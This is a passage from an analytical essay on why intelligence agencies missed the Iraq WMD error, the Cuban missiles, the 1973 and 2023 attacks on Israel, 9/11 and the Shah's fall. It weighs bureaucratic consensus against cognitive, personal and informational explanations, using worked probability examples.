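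These denials are some evidence, but few analysts would admit to distorting a judgement before a war, and some may have done it without noticing. The intelligence officer for the Near East described a climate in which the White House was focused on Iraq's weapons and analysts increasingly thought war was inevitable, but he did not think this had determined the conclusions. The Energy Department's remark about not wanting to speak up before the war is harder to dismiss.

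The Carnegie Endowment's *WMD in Iraq* (2004) says the difference between earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" political influence. The timing supports this only in part. Analysts raised the biological estimate in 2000, under President Clinton, because of Curveball's reports, and the CIA had decided that the tubes were for centrifuges before the September 11 attacks. The chemical estimate is more consistent with political influence. As late as 2002, analysts had put the stockpile at no more than 100 tons and had found no sign of large-scale production. They raised it to as much as 500 tons during the months when the White House was making its case, although they also had the photographs of the trucks as evidence.

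Jervis also thought politicisation was not the main cause. He noted that the administration had pressed hard for evidence of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and that the CIA had largely resisted. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons.

Political leaders can also misuse intelligence without changing it. The commission had no authority to investigate this, but the Senate committee later did. When the committee released its last reports, its chairman, Jay Rockefeller, said that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*. If so, part of the false alarm came from outside the agencies, and changing how they coordinate estimates would not have prevented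 that part.

### Was it a reasonable mistake?

Jervis gave the most serious reply to the inquiries, arguing that the agencies' central judgement was wrong but plausible given Iraq's behaviour. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, hidden his programmes, obstructed inspectors and accepted years of sanctions when he could apparently have ended them by cooperating. From this it was natural to conclude that he had something to hide.

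Jervis also thought "groupthink" was too loose a label for an estimate that came from hundreds of people in rival agencies, some of whom argued fiercely about the aluminum tubes. Analysts with the same evidence and the same memory of 1991 can reach the same conclusion without pressuring each other.

His point about foreign services is a weaker defence of the agencies' reasoning than it looks. The commission found that Western services had shared reports, and even analysis, without saying who their sources were. Several could have been relying on Curveball without knowing it, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

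Jervis faulted the analysis, but thought that better procedures would mainly have lowered the agencies' stated certainty without reversing their conclusion. The CIA's reasoning about mobile laboratories shows how. After inspectors failed to find any, the agency wrote in a memorandum for a senior official that "years of fruitless searches" indicated that the laboratories "are well hidden". But a failed search can never make it more likely that the laboratories exist. Suppose analysts thought before any search that there was an 80% chance they existed, or odds of 4 to 1. If inspectors had an even chance of missing real laboratories, and would certainly find nothing if there were none, a fruitless search should halve the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. If the laboratories were impossible to find, the figure would stay at 80%.

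An estimate written this way would have told Congress that Iraq probably had such weapons, that the agencies had little recent evidence, and that one unexamined informant had supplied most of the biological case. It is hard to say whether this would have changed the vote for war, which came within two weeks of the estimate. Stuart Cohen, who was running the National Intelligence Council when the estimate came out, did not accept even this much criticism. He wrote in a defence, reprinted by ProCon, that the agencies had been "on solid ground".

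### Who thought that Iraq had no weapons?

The consensus explanation has trouble with the most important question, whether Iraq had chemical and biological weapons at all. It requires that someone had the right insight, but neither the State Department's bureau nor the Air Force disputed that the weapons existed. The bureau dissented only about the nuclear programme. The Air Force disagreed that Iraq had designed a small drone to spread germs, and suggested that the drone was mainly for reconnaissance.

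Two analysts at the Army centre later said that the officer in charge of the estimate had deliberately left out their lower figure for the chemical stockpile, 10 to 100 tons. The commission rejected this claim after comparing it with their written comments on the draft. The analysts had asked for somewhat softer wording, such as "up to" 500 tons instead of "as much as" 500, and had passed up several chances to dissent. In any case, they too believed that Iraq had a stockpile.

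A senior chemical weapons analyst came closest to a correct reading. He told the commission that he and some colleagues had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports "pushed" them the other way, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Nobody seems to have silenced these analysts. They changed their minds because they believed reports that were false.

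The agencies did have signals, in Wohlstetter's sense. Several informants said before the war that Iraq had no such weapons, and one explained that Iraq would never admit this because doing so would be suicidal in the Middle East. Case officers and analysts thought these reports were disinformation. This was a failure of judgement, since nobody in the agencies is known to have understood the reports and argued for them.

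The commission wanted agencies to set up groups to argue the contrary case, and it approved of the National Intelligence Council's new requirement that the agencies that collect information check their sources before an estimate came out. Such a check might well have exposed the weakness of the biological evidence. Making analysts prove that a weapons programme exists before they report one would be riskier. In November 1990 the agencies had found no formal, coordinated nuclear programme in Iraq, so they judged that it was unlikely to have a bomb until the late 1990s. They discovered in 1991 that this was an underestimate. Requiring proof would have corrected the 2002 estimate but not the 1990 one, and the agencies would have needed better sources inside Iraq to get both right.

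## Had someone inside seen the surprise coming?

Hardly anyone in the American agencies seems to have believed in 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, so there was little insight for colleagues to suppress. Before a surprise move by an adversary, however, someone inside has tended to notice at least part of what was coming. This was true of the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba in 1962, the October 1973 war, the September 11 attacks and Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023.

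These warnings failed for different reasons. Sometimes colleagues or superiors read a warning and honestly did not believe it. Sometimes people kept their doubts to themselves, or cut someone else's, because dissent would have got them into trouble. Sometimes a warning stayed in an office that could do nothing with it and never reached the people who needed it.

Only fear of dissenting clearly passes the motive test. Disbelief passes if people rejected the warning for the sake of agreement, but not if they weighed the evidence and got it wrong. Cases where the information never reached the right people fail the test, because those who might have suppressed it didn't know about it.

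| Surprise | Who had noticed something | What mainly stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | The CIA's director, from August | Disbelief, and a cut in the flights that could have settled the question |
| Attack on Israel, October 1973 | A lieutenant, and by the end most of the senior specialists | Disbelief by a few powerful officers, with some fear of dissenting |
| September 11, 2001 | FBI agents in Phoenix and Minneapolis, and CIA officers tracking two hijackers | Information that never reached the right desk |
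| Hamas attack on Israel, 2023 | A signals intelligence analyst, in July | Disbelief |

### Cuba, 1962

Unlike most people whose warnings are ignored, John McCone was the director of the CIA. On 10 August 1962 he told a meeting in Secretary of State Dean Rusk's conference room that Soviet shipments to Cuba had suddenly increased, and he speculated that they might include medium-range missiles. According to his own list in the CIA document collection *Prelude to Crisis*, he repeated the warning to the same group on 21 August and to President Kennedy on 22 and 23 August.

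Then McCone left Washington to get married and spent most of September on honeymoon in France. On 29 August a U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for anti-aircraft missiles in Cuba. He thought such expensive defences made sense only if Moscow wanted to stop American aircraft from seeing something else. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, a State Department summary, lists five cables in which he pressed his deputy, Marshall Carter, about this between 7 and 20 September.

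The CIA's analysts did consider his argument. Carter passed it to the Board of National Estimates, the senior group that Kent chaired, which answered within a day. It was "still persuaded" that there were better explanations for the defences, and it thought Moscow would not find a major offensive build-up worth the danger of American intervention. On 19 September the agencies issued a special estimate with the same conclusion. McCone objected the next day that a base in Cuba would give Moscow such a strong bargaining position elsewhere that it might take an unexpected risk. Carter's staff passed this on too, but nobody changed the estimate. Lyman Kirkpatrick, the CIA's executive director, gave the reason in a memorandum: "It had already been endorsed by the Intelligence Community and released."

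This was partly a bureaucracy protecting its agreed text, but McCone had an argument and no direct evidence. Holland (2005), in *The "Photo Gap" that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, points out that Moscow had already sent the same anti-aircraft missile to other client states. Suppose an analyst thought there was a 10% chance that the Soviets would put nuclear missiles in Cuba. If they meant to, they would certainly send anti-aircraft missiles to protect them, and if they didn't, there was still a 60% chance they would send the anti-aircraft missiles. Discovering the anti-aircraft sites should then have raised the probability of nuclear missiles from 10% to about 16%. That is too low to reverse the estimate, but high enough to justify photographing the island as often as possible.

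McCone asked for this as well, but senior officials got in the way. One U-2 had strayed into Soviet airspace on 30 August, and another had just disappeared over China. On 10 September Rusk and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, insisted on safer routes over Cuba. They feared an international incident, and after the Bay of Pigs they suspected that some officers would welcome one. They replaced a long flight over the island with four that stayed offshore or crossed small parts of it. Holland quotes James Reber, who chaired the committee that planned the flights, as saying that "good intelligence officers just listen" when people of such rank draw the routes.

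Planners also cancelled any flight if they expected more than 25% cloud cover, so the first of the four did not take off until 26 September. Recognisable missile equipment had reached western Cuba on 17 or 18 September, but the CIA identified it only on 15 October, from photographs taken the day before.

In an essay for the Hoover Institution (2012), the political scientist Amy Zegart gives the best organisational explanation of the estimate itself. The agencies issued four estimates touching on Cuba between January and September 1962, and none contained a dissent. By the fourth, about 70 ships had delivered Soviet weapons and construction equipment since mid-July, several times as much as in the first half of the year. The agencies still judged that Soviet policy was "fundamentally unaltered".

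Zegart argues that coordination favours consistency, because revising the estimate would have required every agency to give up a position it had already signed. A revised estimate would also have looked like admitting a mistake a few weeks before congressional elections, after the president had publicly called the build-up defensive.

Her account also explains why McCone never recorded a dissent in the estimate. Analysts in Kent's system reasoned from evidence to a judgement, and dissenting footnotes were normally about evidence. McCone had a hypothesis and was looking for evidence, so he made his case to senior officials in person and by cable.

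The account is plausible, but Zegart mostly infers the pressure from the procedure. She does not identify an estimator who suspected missiles and signed the text anyway, and she concedes that political considerations may not have been in the foreground. Kent (1964) defended the estimate on its merits in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, and thought that the evidence available before the flight of 14 October should not have changed its main judgement. McCone wrote that his agency had received 3,500 reports of missiles from agents and refugees before the crisis, and that only eight, or about one in 440, looked reasonably valid in retrospect. The president's intelligence advisers counted 35, which is still only one in a hundred. Holland quotes Kent's view that McCone would have faced opposition from the whole intelligence board and from the four diplomats whose judgement of the Soviet Union mattered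 most to the president. Those diplomats had no estimate to protect, which suggests that most people disagreed with McCone because they found him unconvincing.

Some of the blockage also came from lost information. The estimators reasoned that the Soviet Union had never put such missiles even in its satellite states. But in January 1961 a memorandum to the secretary of state had reported a working group's conclusion that as many as 200 medium-range missiles might have gone to East Germany. Zegart could not establish why the estimate left this out.

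CIA analysts also had to send any report that photographs could confirm to the agency's photographic centre first. They mistook this rule for a ban on publishing anything about offensive weapons without photographic proof, so the president's daily summary did not mention a possible offensive build-up before 14 October. The first credible report of missiles from a human source reached the agencies on 21 September, two days too late for the estimate, according to Keeley (2022) in *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*.

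### Israel, October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973. Israel's Military Intelligence had concluded that morning that war was coming, but expected the attack at six in the evening. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry chaired by the president of Israel's Supreme Court, put much of the blame on what Israelis called "the conception". According to this theory, Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to attack Israel's main airfields, and Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt.

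The head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, had also promised the army enough warning to call up its reserves in an orderly way. The army based its plans on that promise, but the commission found no grounds for it.

Military Intelligence had received good evidence against the conception months earlier. The political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph wrote a study of the failure for the research division in 1998, which the Israeli army published as *A Short Journey to the Heart of the Intelligence Failure* (Bar-Joseph, 2023). In October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his senior commanders that Egypt would have to fight with the weapons it had, and then replaced the war minister, who doubted that it could. Reports of this, including orders to plan a crossing of the Suez Canal, reached Military Intelligence in January 1973. In February its analysts still wrote that Egypt's leaders knew they were militarily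 weak and that this would hold them back.

The best-known warner in this case is Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer at Southern Command, which faced the Egyptians across the canal. On 1 and 3 October, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers on signs that Egypt was preparing for war. The official view was that Egypt was holding an exercise, and Gedalia did not send the papers on to headquarters. The commission recommended dismissing Gedalia, Zeira and two officers in the research department, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*.

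Siman-Tov clearly had the insight, since he put his reading in writing several days before the attack. It is just as clear that Gedalia did not send his papers on to headquarters. Gedalia's motive is less clear, because he may have been afraid to contradict headquarters or may simply have believed it. Sending the papers might not have changed much, since headquarters had already explained away many other warnings.

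Other incidents are better evidence of a climate that discouraged dissent. Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* describes commission records showing that superiors reprimanded an intelligence officer who warned shortly before the war that Syria would attack. Others who heard about the reprimand would have learned that dissent was risky. Colonel Menahem Digli, who was in charge of secret equipment that could tap Arab military communications, testified that he asked Zeira two or three times a day to switch it on during the week before the war. Zeira refused, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Israel Failed to Activate Top Secret System Ahead of Yom Kippur War*. He may have thought using it was too risky, but he was also refusing evidence that could have tested his own opinion.

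On the morning of 5 October, Military Intelligence sent out a bulletin with a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. A later reconstruction found that by then, five of the six senior analysts covering the two countries thought war certain or highly likely. But paragraph 40 of the bulletin said the probability of renewed fighting was low. Ministers and generals took this as the view of Israeli intelligence, because Military Intelligence was the only body that wrote assessments.

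The official judgement in 1973 was closer to the opinion of a few men than to a consensus. Bar-Joseph attributes much of the failure to Yona Bendman, the head of the Egyptian branch, who ruled out war until it began. The head of the research department and his two deputies had no research experience on Egypt, so they treated Bendman as the authority on Egyptian intentions, and Zeira relied on him to support his own firm view. An American-style estimate might have served Israel better, because the majority could at least have formally backed a different judgement. The bureaucracy did block an insight, but not through coordination among equals.

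The warnings may have been less obvious than they now appear. The Agranat Commission heard from only five research officers and spent about four pages on the inner workings of their department. Bar-Joseph acknowledges that the reports he used were almost all warnings, because an earlier researcher had set out to collect warnings. He thinks few reassuring reports existed, but he could not check everything the analysts had received.

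In *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Shlaim (1976) argued that the commission had made the signals look clearer than they were. The Arab states had worked hard to mislead Israel. For example, they planted a newspaper story in Lebanon about neglected Soviet equipment at the canal, and the Syrians dug in their tanks as if for defense.

The army went on alert in the spring of 1973 because of reports of Egyptian preparations. Zeira thought war unlikely, and no war came. To overrule him in October, his colleagues would have had to trust the kind of evidence that seemed to have misled them in May.

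On the American side, an intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, became convinced in September 1973 that war was imminent, and others there gradually agreed. But the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* explains that the agency's rules did not let it issue finished intelligence. The intern briefed the CIA on 4 October, evidently without changing its assessment, since two days later the CIA was still telling Kissinger that war was unlikely.

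### September 11, 2001

In the weeks before September 11, three FBI field offices each came across part of the plot. Kenneth Williams, an agent in Phoenix, noticed that several Islamist extremists were attending American flight schools. In July he wrote a memo suggesting that the FBI contact the schools, investigate particular people and tell other agencies, including the CIA. In August agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, who wanted to learn to fly a 747, had paid about $6,000 in cash for time on a simulator and lacked the usual qualifications. The New York office began looking for two al-Qaeda suspects, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who later helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon.

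None of these offices knew what the others had. Zegart describes agents in Minneapolis who were struggling to get a warrant to search Moussaoui's belongings and did not know about the Phoenix memorandum. They also did not know that the FBI was holding another terrorist who could have identified him from an al-Qaeda training camp. The New York agent searched hotels for the two suspects while the San Diego office had an informant who knew both men. The Phoenix memorandum reached headquarters, but nobody there acted on it before the attacks.

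The CIA had lost track of the same two men much earlier. According to the 9/11 Commission, CIA officers knew by early 2000 that al-Mihdhar had an American visa, and by March that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. They did not ask until late August 2001 for the men to be put on the watch list that could have kept them out of the country, and by then both were already in the United States.

Consensus does little to explain most of this. There was no draft for other offices to weaken and no majority for an agent to defy. Each office honestly recorded what it knew, but nobody had the job of reading all the records. Zegart counted 23 signals of a major attack on the United States in the two years before September 11, and argues that in each case someone noticed something important and the bureaucracy then lost it.

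None of these leads was a prediction of the attacks either. Williams had spotted a pattern and wanted people to look into it. The closest was a warning from a Minneapolis supervisor, who told headquarters he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center. He later told the 9/11 Commission that he had said this to get headquarters to take the case seriously. The headquarters agent replied that this was not going to happen, and officials there thought they lacked the evidence of a foreign connection that the warrant required.

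Michael Scheuer, who ran the CIA's unit on Osama bin Laden, is a better candidate for a dissenter who was punished. Jones recounts in *Constructing Cassandra* that in 1999 Scheuer went outside his chain of command and emailed the CIA's director, George Tenet, about the danger from al-Qaeda. Within days he lost his post, and the CIA gave him a junior library job with no real work. His colleagues could have concluded that going over a manager's head was unwise.

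But the story is a weak example of suppressed insight. Tenet had already told his senior staff in December 1998 that they were at war with bin Laden. Scheuer had also clashed with superiors about how to go after bin Laden, and the CIA continued to report that bin Laden was dangerous after Scheuer's removal.

The 9/11 Commission still thought that the agencies had failed to step back and grasp the threat. Schmitt, in *Truth to Power*, summarises its complaint as a lack of "imagination". The agencies had written no new National Intelligence Estimate on terrorism since 1995, apart from a short update in 1997 that gave bin Laden three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. The commission thought that the conventional wisdom treated bin Laden as dangerous but not radically new, and that a new estimate might have forced officials to debate that view.

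Paul Pillar, a former deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorism centre, objected strongly to this account. He thought the commission had judged years of work by one type of document, although the agencies had also been warning officials about bin Laden in briefings and shorter papers. The commission's own notes partly support him. They list a CIA paper from June 1998 on bin Laden's threat to attack American aircraft, and "Bin Ladin Determined to Strike in US" from August 2001. The commission could fairly answer that none of these papers described the whole organisation and its strategy. If Pillar is right, though, officials did hear the agencies' general warning. They lacked the date and method of the attack, which a bolder estimate would probably not have supplied.

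### Israel, 7 October 2023

Fifty years after the 1973 war, gunmen from Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence and killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Within days, Radio Free's *A Half Century Ago, Another Major Intel Failure Saw Israel's Leader Resign* (2023) compared the attack to the one in 1973, since Israeli officers had reportedly again mistaken attack preparations for an exercise.

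In November 2023 The New York Times reported that Israel had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack. The document, which the Israelis called "Jericho Wall", ran to about 40 pages. It described a barrage of rockets, drones knocking out cameras and automatic guns along the fence, and gunmen crossing on foot, on motorcycles and by paraglider, much as happened in the attack. Officers considered the plan an aspiration beyond Hamas's abilities.

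In July 2023 an experienced analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, reported that Hamas had just held a day-long exercise that closely matched the plan. A colonel in the division responsible for Gaza praised her work but told her that the scenario was imaginary. She disagreed in writing, arguing that the plan was designed to start a war, and he suggested waiting patiently.

The analyst is one of the clearest examples of someone who had the insight before a surprise attack. Three months in advance, she wrote a specific warning that correctly identified what Hamas was training for, though she did not know the date. She defended it when the colonel, who outranked her, disagreed. They were able to disagree openly, and he had seen her warning and thought it was wrong.

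Soldiers who watched the border on cameras, most of them young women, also noticed unusual activity. After the attack, several said they had reported training, digging and men studying the fence, and that superiors had dismissed their reports or told them to stop raising the issue. This looks more like fear of dissenting, because junior soldiers had little choice but to obey. The evidence is weaker, however, because much of it comes from interviews given after the attack.

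The Israeli army published its own findings in February 2025, blaming a long-standing belief that Hamas was deterred and preferred to govern Gaza in relative calm. Planners had prepared for raids by a few dozen gunmen at a handful of places, but thousands of people crossed the border. During the night before the attack, officers noticed suspicious signs, including Hamas members switching on Israeli SIM cards, but after discussing them decided to wait for more information. In November 2025 a panel of retired officers judged several of the army's inquiries inadequate.

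Disbelief on this scale can have a bureaucratic cause. If everyone knows that the senior officers think Hamas is deterred, it takes an unusually stubborn analyst to argue otherwise. But the belief was not confined to the intelligence services. Pearce argues in *Strategic Blindness* that Israel's political and military leaders had detailed warnings but could not believe that Hamas would carry out its plans. If Pearce is right, the leaders made the same mistake as their analysts, and passing an analyst's warning further up might not have helped.

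### The warners everyone forgets

All four cases have people who look prophetic now, but investigators went looking for them only because the surprises had happened.

Zegart writes that McCone always seemed to find signs of aggressive Soviet behaviour and was often wrong. Someone who always expects the worst will eventually be right, and will then seem to have seen what everyone else missed. An official in 1962 who knew McCone's record would have had good reason to discount his hunch. The Air Force was also wrong when it repeatedly dissented from estimates of Soviet long-range missiles around 1960. It thought the numbers were too low, but satellite photographs later showed that even the majority's figures had been too high. Those dissents are as much a part of the record as the State Department's dissent on Iraq, but few people cite them as a reason to listen to dissenters.

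Some of the research has this problem built in. Jones defines his "Cassandras" as people who anticipated roughly what happened, had good reasons, and were ignored by the agency. That definition leaves out everyone whose reasons seemed just as good but who turned out to be wrong.

Suppose investigators examine ten disasters and find that before nine of them, an analyst gave a warning that colleagues rejected. If the files for the same years also contain 400 rejected warnings about things that never happened, then only 9 of 409 rejected warnings were right, or about 2%. Heeding them all would have meant about 44 false alarms for every disaster foreseen. If the files contain only 30 such warnings, then 9 of 39 were right, or 23%, and heeding them all would have meant about three false alarms for every disaster foreseen. Whether the agency was foolish to reject the nine warnings therefore depends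 on how many other rejected warnings were false, a number no inquiry has collected.

A useful count would therefore have to start with dissents rather than disasters. Researchers would pick a period and a set of subjects, then list every warning or reassurance that went against the official view, before checking what happened. For each one, they would need to record the date, how likely the dissenter and the agency each thought the event was, and why colleagues rejected the dissent. They would also need the same information for warnings that the agency issued.

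Researchers could then compare the probabilities an agency gave with how often the events happened. If it called a group of events 5% likely and they happened 5% of the time, it was right to overrule the people who were sure of them, but if they happened 25% of the time, it was too dismissive. Researchers could also compare the warnings that colleagues blocked with the ones they let through. If blocked warnings came true just as often, review was not separating good warnings from bad ones, and it would be reasonable to suspect that something other than evidence decided which got through.

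Even scoring the results would be difficult. Bar-Joseph reports that much of the intelligence pointed to real Egyptian preparations for war in the spring of 1973. An analyst who warned of war that May would be scored as raising a false alarm, but may have understood Sadat better than Zeira did. Researchers would have to decide in advance how long a warning stays open, and a longer period would make all pessimists look more accurate.

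The worst gap in the evidence would be the dissents that nobody recorded. Printed footnotes in declassified estimates are the easiest dissents to count, but the September 1962 estimate has none, although the CIA's own director disagreed with it. Drafts and coordination comments would add many more, but people are most likely to keep quiet where dissent is most dangerous. If an office has no recorded dissents, its analysts might all have agreed or might have been afraid to object. Confidential surveys that asked analysts for their own probabilities before they saw the official view would help distinguish agreement from fear, if somebody kept the answers and later compared them with events.

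## Could missing information, errors of mind or political leaders explain it instead?

Colleagues who feared dissent, or wanted agreement for its own sake, stopped only some of the warnings before the surprises of 1962, 1973, 2001 and 2023. Scholars have also attributed intelligence failures to the difficulty of the job, the way experts think, the character of particular officials, a shortage of precise information and the conduct of political leaders. Each of these causes should leave different evidence, so an investigator with good files can often distinguish it from bureaucratic consensus.

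### If failures are inevitable

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures. In his view, analysts hedge because the evidence is ambiguous, and reforms fade as people forget the disaster that prompted them. He also thought the usual cures create new problems while solving old ones.

Two cases in his notes illustrate this. Before the October war of 1973, officials disregarded signs of an attack because finished intelligence had played down the danger. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, according to a Senate committee, officials relied on the latest raw reports instead of the analysts' considered judgements. Telling leaders to trust raw reports more would have helped in 1973 but hurt in 1974.

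A false alarm can also discredit someone whose next warning is correct. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility after the country's false alarm in the spring of 1973. Betts learned from the scholar Michael Handel that Elazar complained he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers, so he could not sway his colleagues in October.

Betts repeated a story about a researcher who worked in the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Year after year people brought him predictions of war, and each time he told them there would be none. He reportedly said, "I was only wrong twice." By that count he was right in 46 of 48 years, although his answer never depended on the evidence. An agency that sticks to the accepted view will build up a similar record even if nobody in it is afraid to disagree.

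A CIA analyst makes a modern version of the argument in *The Limits of Prediction* (Bobby W., 2019). He thinks his colleagues are good at extending existing trends but poor at foreseeing breaks in them. A senior analyst once told him that even a seat in a foreign government's cabinet meeting would not reveal what that government would do next. He also cites a panel that CIA director William Casey set up in 1983 to study judgements made before large surprises. The panel found that the worst estimates offered a single outcome based on the "prevailing wisdom of the times", which biased them towards continuity.

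That finding fits both explanations, because prevailing wisdom can be an honest best guess or a view that nobody dares to question. Counting all dissents, including the mistaken ones, would help to separate the two explanations. If surprises are simply hard to foresee, dissenters should do no better than the agency over many cases.

Betts's argument that intelligence failures are inevitable cannot explain why a particular one happened. Wirtz (2024), in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?*, finds a paradox in Betts's work, which holds that failures are inevitable even though accurate signals always exist beforehand.

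### What experts already believe

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, thought the main obstacles were in analysts' own minds. His *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) collects articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, applying psychological experiments to their work. Analysts need some expectations about what matters to cope with a mass of reports, but Heuer argued that these mindsets form quickly and change slowly. In one experiment, people who briefly saw trick playing cards, such as a red spade, often reported ordinary ones.

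More information does not necessarily help. Heuer described a study in which experienced handicappers predicted horse races using five pieces of information, then ten, twenty and forty. They became steadily more confident but, on average, no more accurate.

A mindset can survive a lot of contrary evidence if the evidence arrives in small pieces. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 2% chance that a government will fall this year. Over several months, ten independent reports arrive, each twice as likely if the government is going to fall as if it is not. Together, they should raise the chance to about 95%. But if the analyst compares each report with the original belief and then files it away, each one raises the chance only to about 4%, and the analyst reasonably concludes ten times that the government is probably safe.

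An analyst can hold on to a wrong view despite contrary evidence even when nobody pressures or blocks them, so a wrong view that persists is weak support for the consensus explanation. Better evidence would come from foreign diplomats, journalists and academics who shared the analyst's assumptions. Pressure from the agency's managers and colleagues should not affect them, so if they were equally wrong, the cause was probably a shared belief.

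### Iran in 1978

Jervis was able to make this comparison for the fall of the Shah of Iran. In autumn 1978, the head of the CIA's analytic branch told Congress that the unrest in Iran seemed to be diminishing. A few weeks later the Shah had to install a military government, and early in 1979 his regime collapsed. The CIA asked Jervis and a senior analyst, John Devlin, to find out what had gone wrong. Devlin and Jervis (1979), in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977–7 November 1978*, judged the agency's analysis by the information available before November.

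That information was poor. The CIA had two political analysts working on Iran, and almost no Americans there spoke good Farsi. The analysts received only one of the cassette tapes that the exiled religious leader Ayatollah Khomeini was using to reach Iranians, although the lead analyst had told the CIA's office in Tehran where in the bazaar to look. The Shah's secret police collected a great deal about the protests but did not share it. Nobody in the agency knew that the Shah had cancer.

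The rest of the failure came from the analysts' beliefs. They thought that the opposition would split, and that the Shah would crack down if the danger became serious. They could not discover that either belief was wrong until it was too late, and they took the absence of a crackdown as a sign that all was well.

Suppose they thought there was a 20% chance that the unrest threatened the regime, and that the Shah was 90% likely to use massive force if it did and certain not to otherwise. His restraint should then have lowered the chance they gave to serious danger to about 2%. If they had thought him hesitant, and only 50% likely to use force against a real threat, that chance would have fallen only to 11%. The 2% estimate depended on their judgement of the Shah's character, which CIA assessments from the decade after the 1953 coup had described more accurately.

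Few people seem to have had the right insight about Iran. Jervis found no sign in his interviews that analysts had suppressed doubts to avoid disturbing their superiors or readers, though he accepted that such biases can be unconscious. He argued that if analysts had been suppressing doubts, journalists and diplomats from countries less tied to the Shah should have understood the situation much sooner, and they generally had not. Academic experts expected a liberal, middle-class opposition and missed the importance of religion, as the analysts did.

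The State Department's intelligence bureau was more pessimistic, but the evidence that anyone blocked its view is mixed. In September 1978 the State Department drafted a paper concluding that the Shah was no longer in immediate danger, but that there was "considerable question" whether he could survive another 18 to 24 months. It took more than two weeks to commission and write, and officials then dropped it in favour of a shorter estimate, which was out of date by the end of October. The bureaucracy was slow, but even this paper would have misled anyone who wanted to know about the next six months.

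Coordination still did some harm. The CIA normally had to clear items for its daily publication with the State Department and the Pentagon's intelligence agency, and Devlin and Jervis thought this was one reason analysts often stopped short of stating the full implications of their evidence. In mid-September, several items implied, without saying so, that the Shah would fail to win over moderate clerics. People drafting the National Intelligence Estimate did not challenge each other's sections and spent most of their effort on subtle changes of wording. The process did not overrule anyone who thought the Shah would fall, but it gave people little reason to consider whether he might.

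While consulting for the CIA on the Soviet Union, Jervis learned of a purer case of consensus. A task force had struggled to agree on how many people Soviet shelters could protect. About six months after it published its figure, a defector gave credible evidence that the assumed space per person was off by 50%. The chairman told the agencies' representatives that they could spend a year reviewing everything, or change the estimated shelter area by 50% in the other direction and keep the total. They quickly chose the second option. Jervis heard this from the chairman, and the true number of protected people is unknown. But the representatives clearly put their agreement ahead of the evidence, and Jervis found nothing comparable in the files on Iran.

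### Officials in key positions

Some failures may depend less on the organisation than on who runs it. *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017), by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott, develops this idea by comparing failures with later successes in the same war, which keeps the country and much of the organisation the same. In June 1941, for example, Stalin dismissed repeated warnings of a German invasion, but by the battle for Moscow that winter he was making better use of intelligence.

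In explaining the 1973 failure, Bar-Joseph emphasises the personalities of Zeira and Bendman, the two intelligence officers most sure there would be no war. In earlier work with the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, he argued that both men had a strong need for cognitive closure, meaning that they wanted a firm answer and disliked reopening the question. Someone with this trait can stop a warning even if he has no wish to agree with colleagues.

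The comparison has a weakness because the failure always comes first. After an invasion, everyone knows the enemy is willing to fight, so the next attack is easier to believe in, whoever is in charge. Hindsight can also make an official who was wrong seem rigid, when the same firmness in a successful official would look like good judgement. To avoid this bias, psychologists would need assessments of the officials made before anyone knew the outcome.

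Investigators can test whether an official's character caused a failure by comparing judgements before and after that official leaves. If it did, judgements should change soon afterwards, even if the procedures stay the same. If consensus was the cause, the successor should soon be approving much the same papers. An organisation that lets one official silence the majority still has a design fault, but more coordination might fix it.

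### Warnings precise enough to act on

Analysts may also be right in general but unable to say where or when an attack will come. Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, argued in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) that broad strategic warnings are fairly easy to get but seldom prevent attacks. Preventing an attack takes precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to act on it.

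His comparison of Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later illustrates both conditions. By May 1942 American codebreakers in Hawaii knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF". They thought this was Midway, but some officers in Washington doubted it. The codebreakers had Midway send an unencrypted radio message saying that its water plant had broken down, and soon afterwards they intercepted a Japanese report that "AF" was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who trusted the codebreakers, had his aircraft carriers waiting when the Japanese arrived.

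Offices in Hawaii and Washington also disagreed before Midway, but the codebreakers devised a test that showed who was right. The two offices therefore didn't need to find wording they could both accept. A warning that "war is possible" can't be tested this way, so a dispute over it is more likely to end in compromise.

Dahl also studied more than 200 failed terrorist plots against the United States, which helps because inquiries usually look only at disasters. But precise intelligence is almost bound to appear in the cases where a plot was stopped, since the police cannot stop a plot without knowing something specific about it. It is also hard to measure how receptive a leader was except by whether the leader acted.

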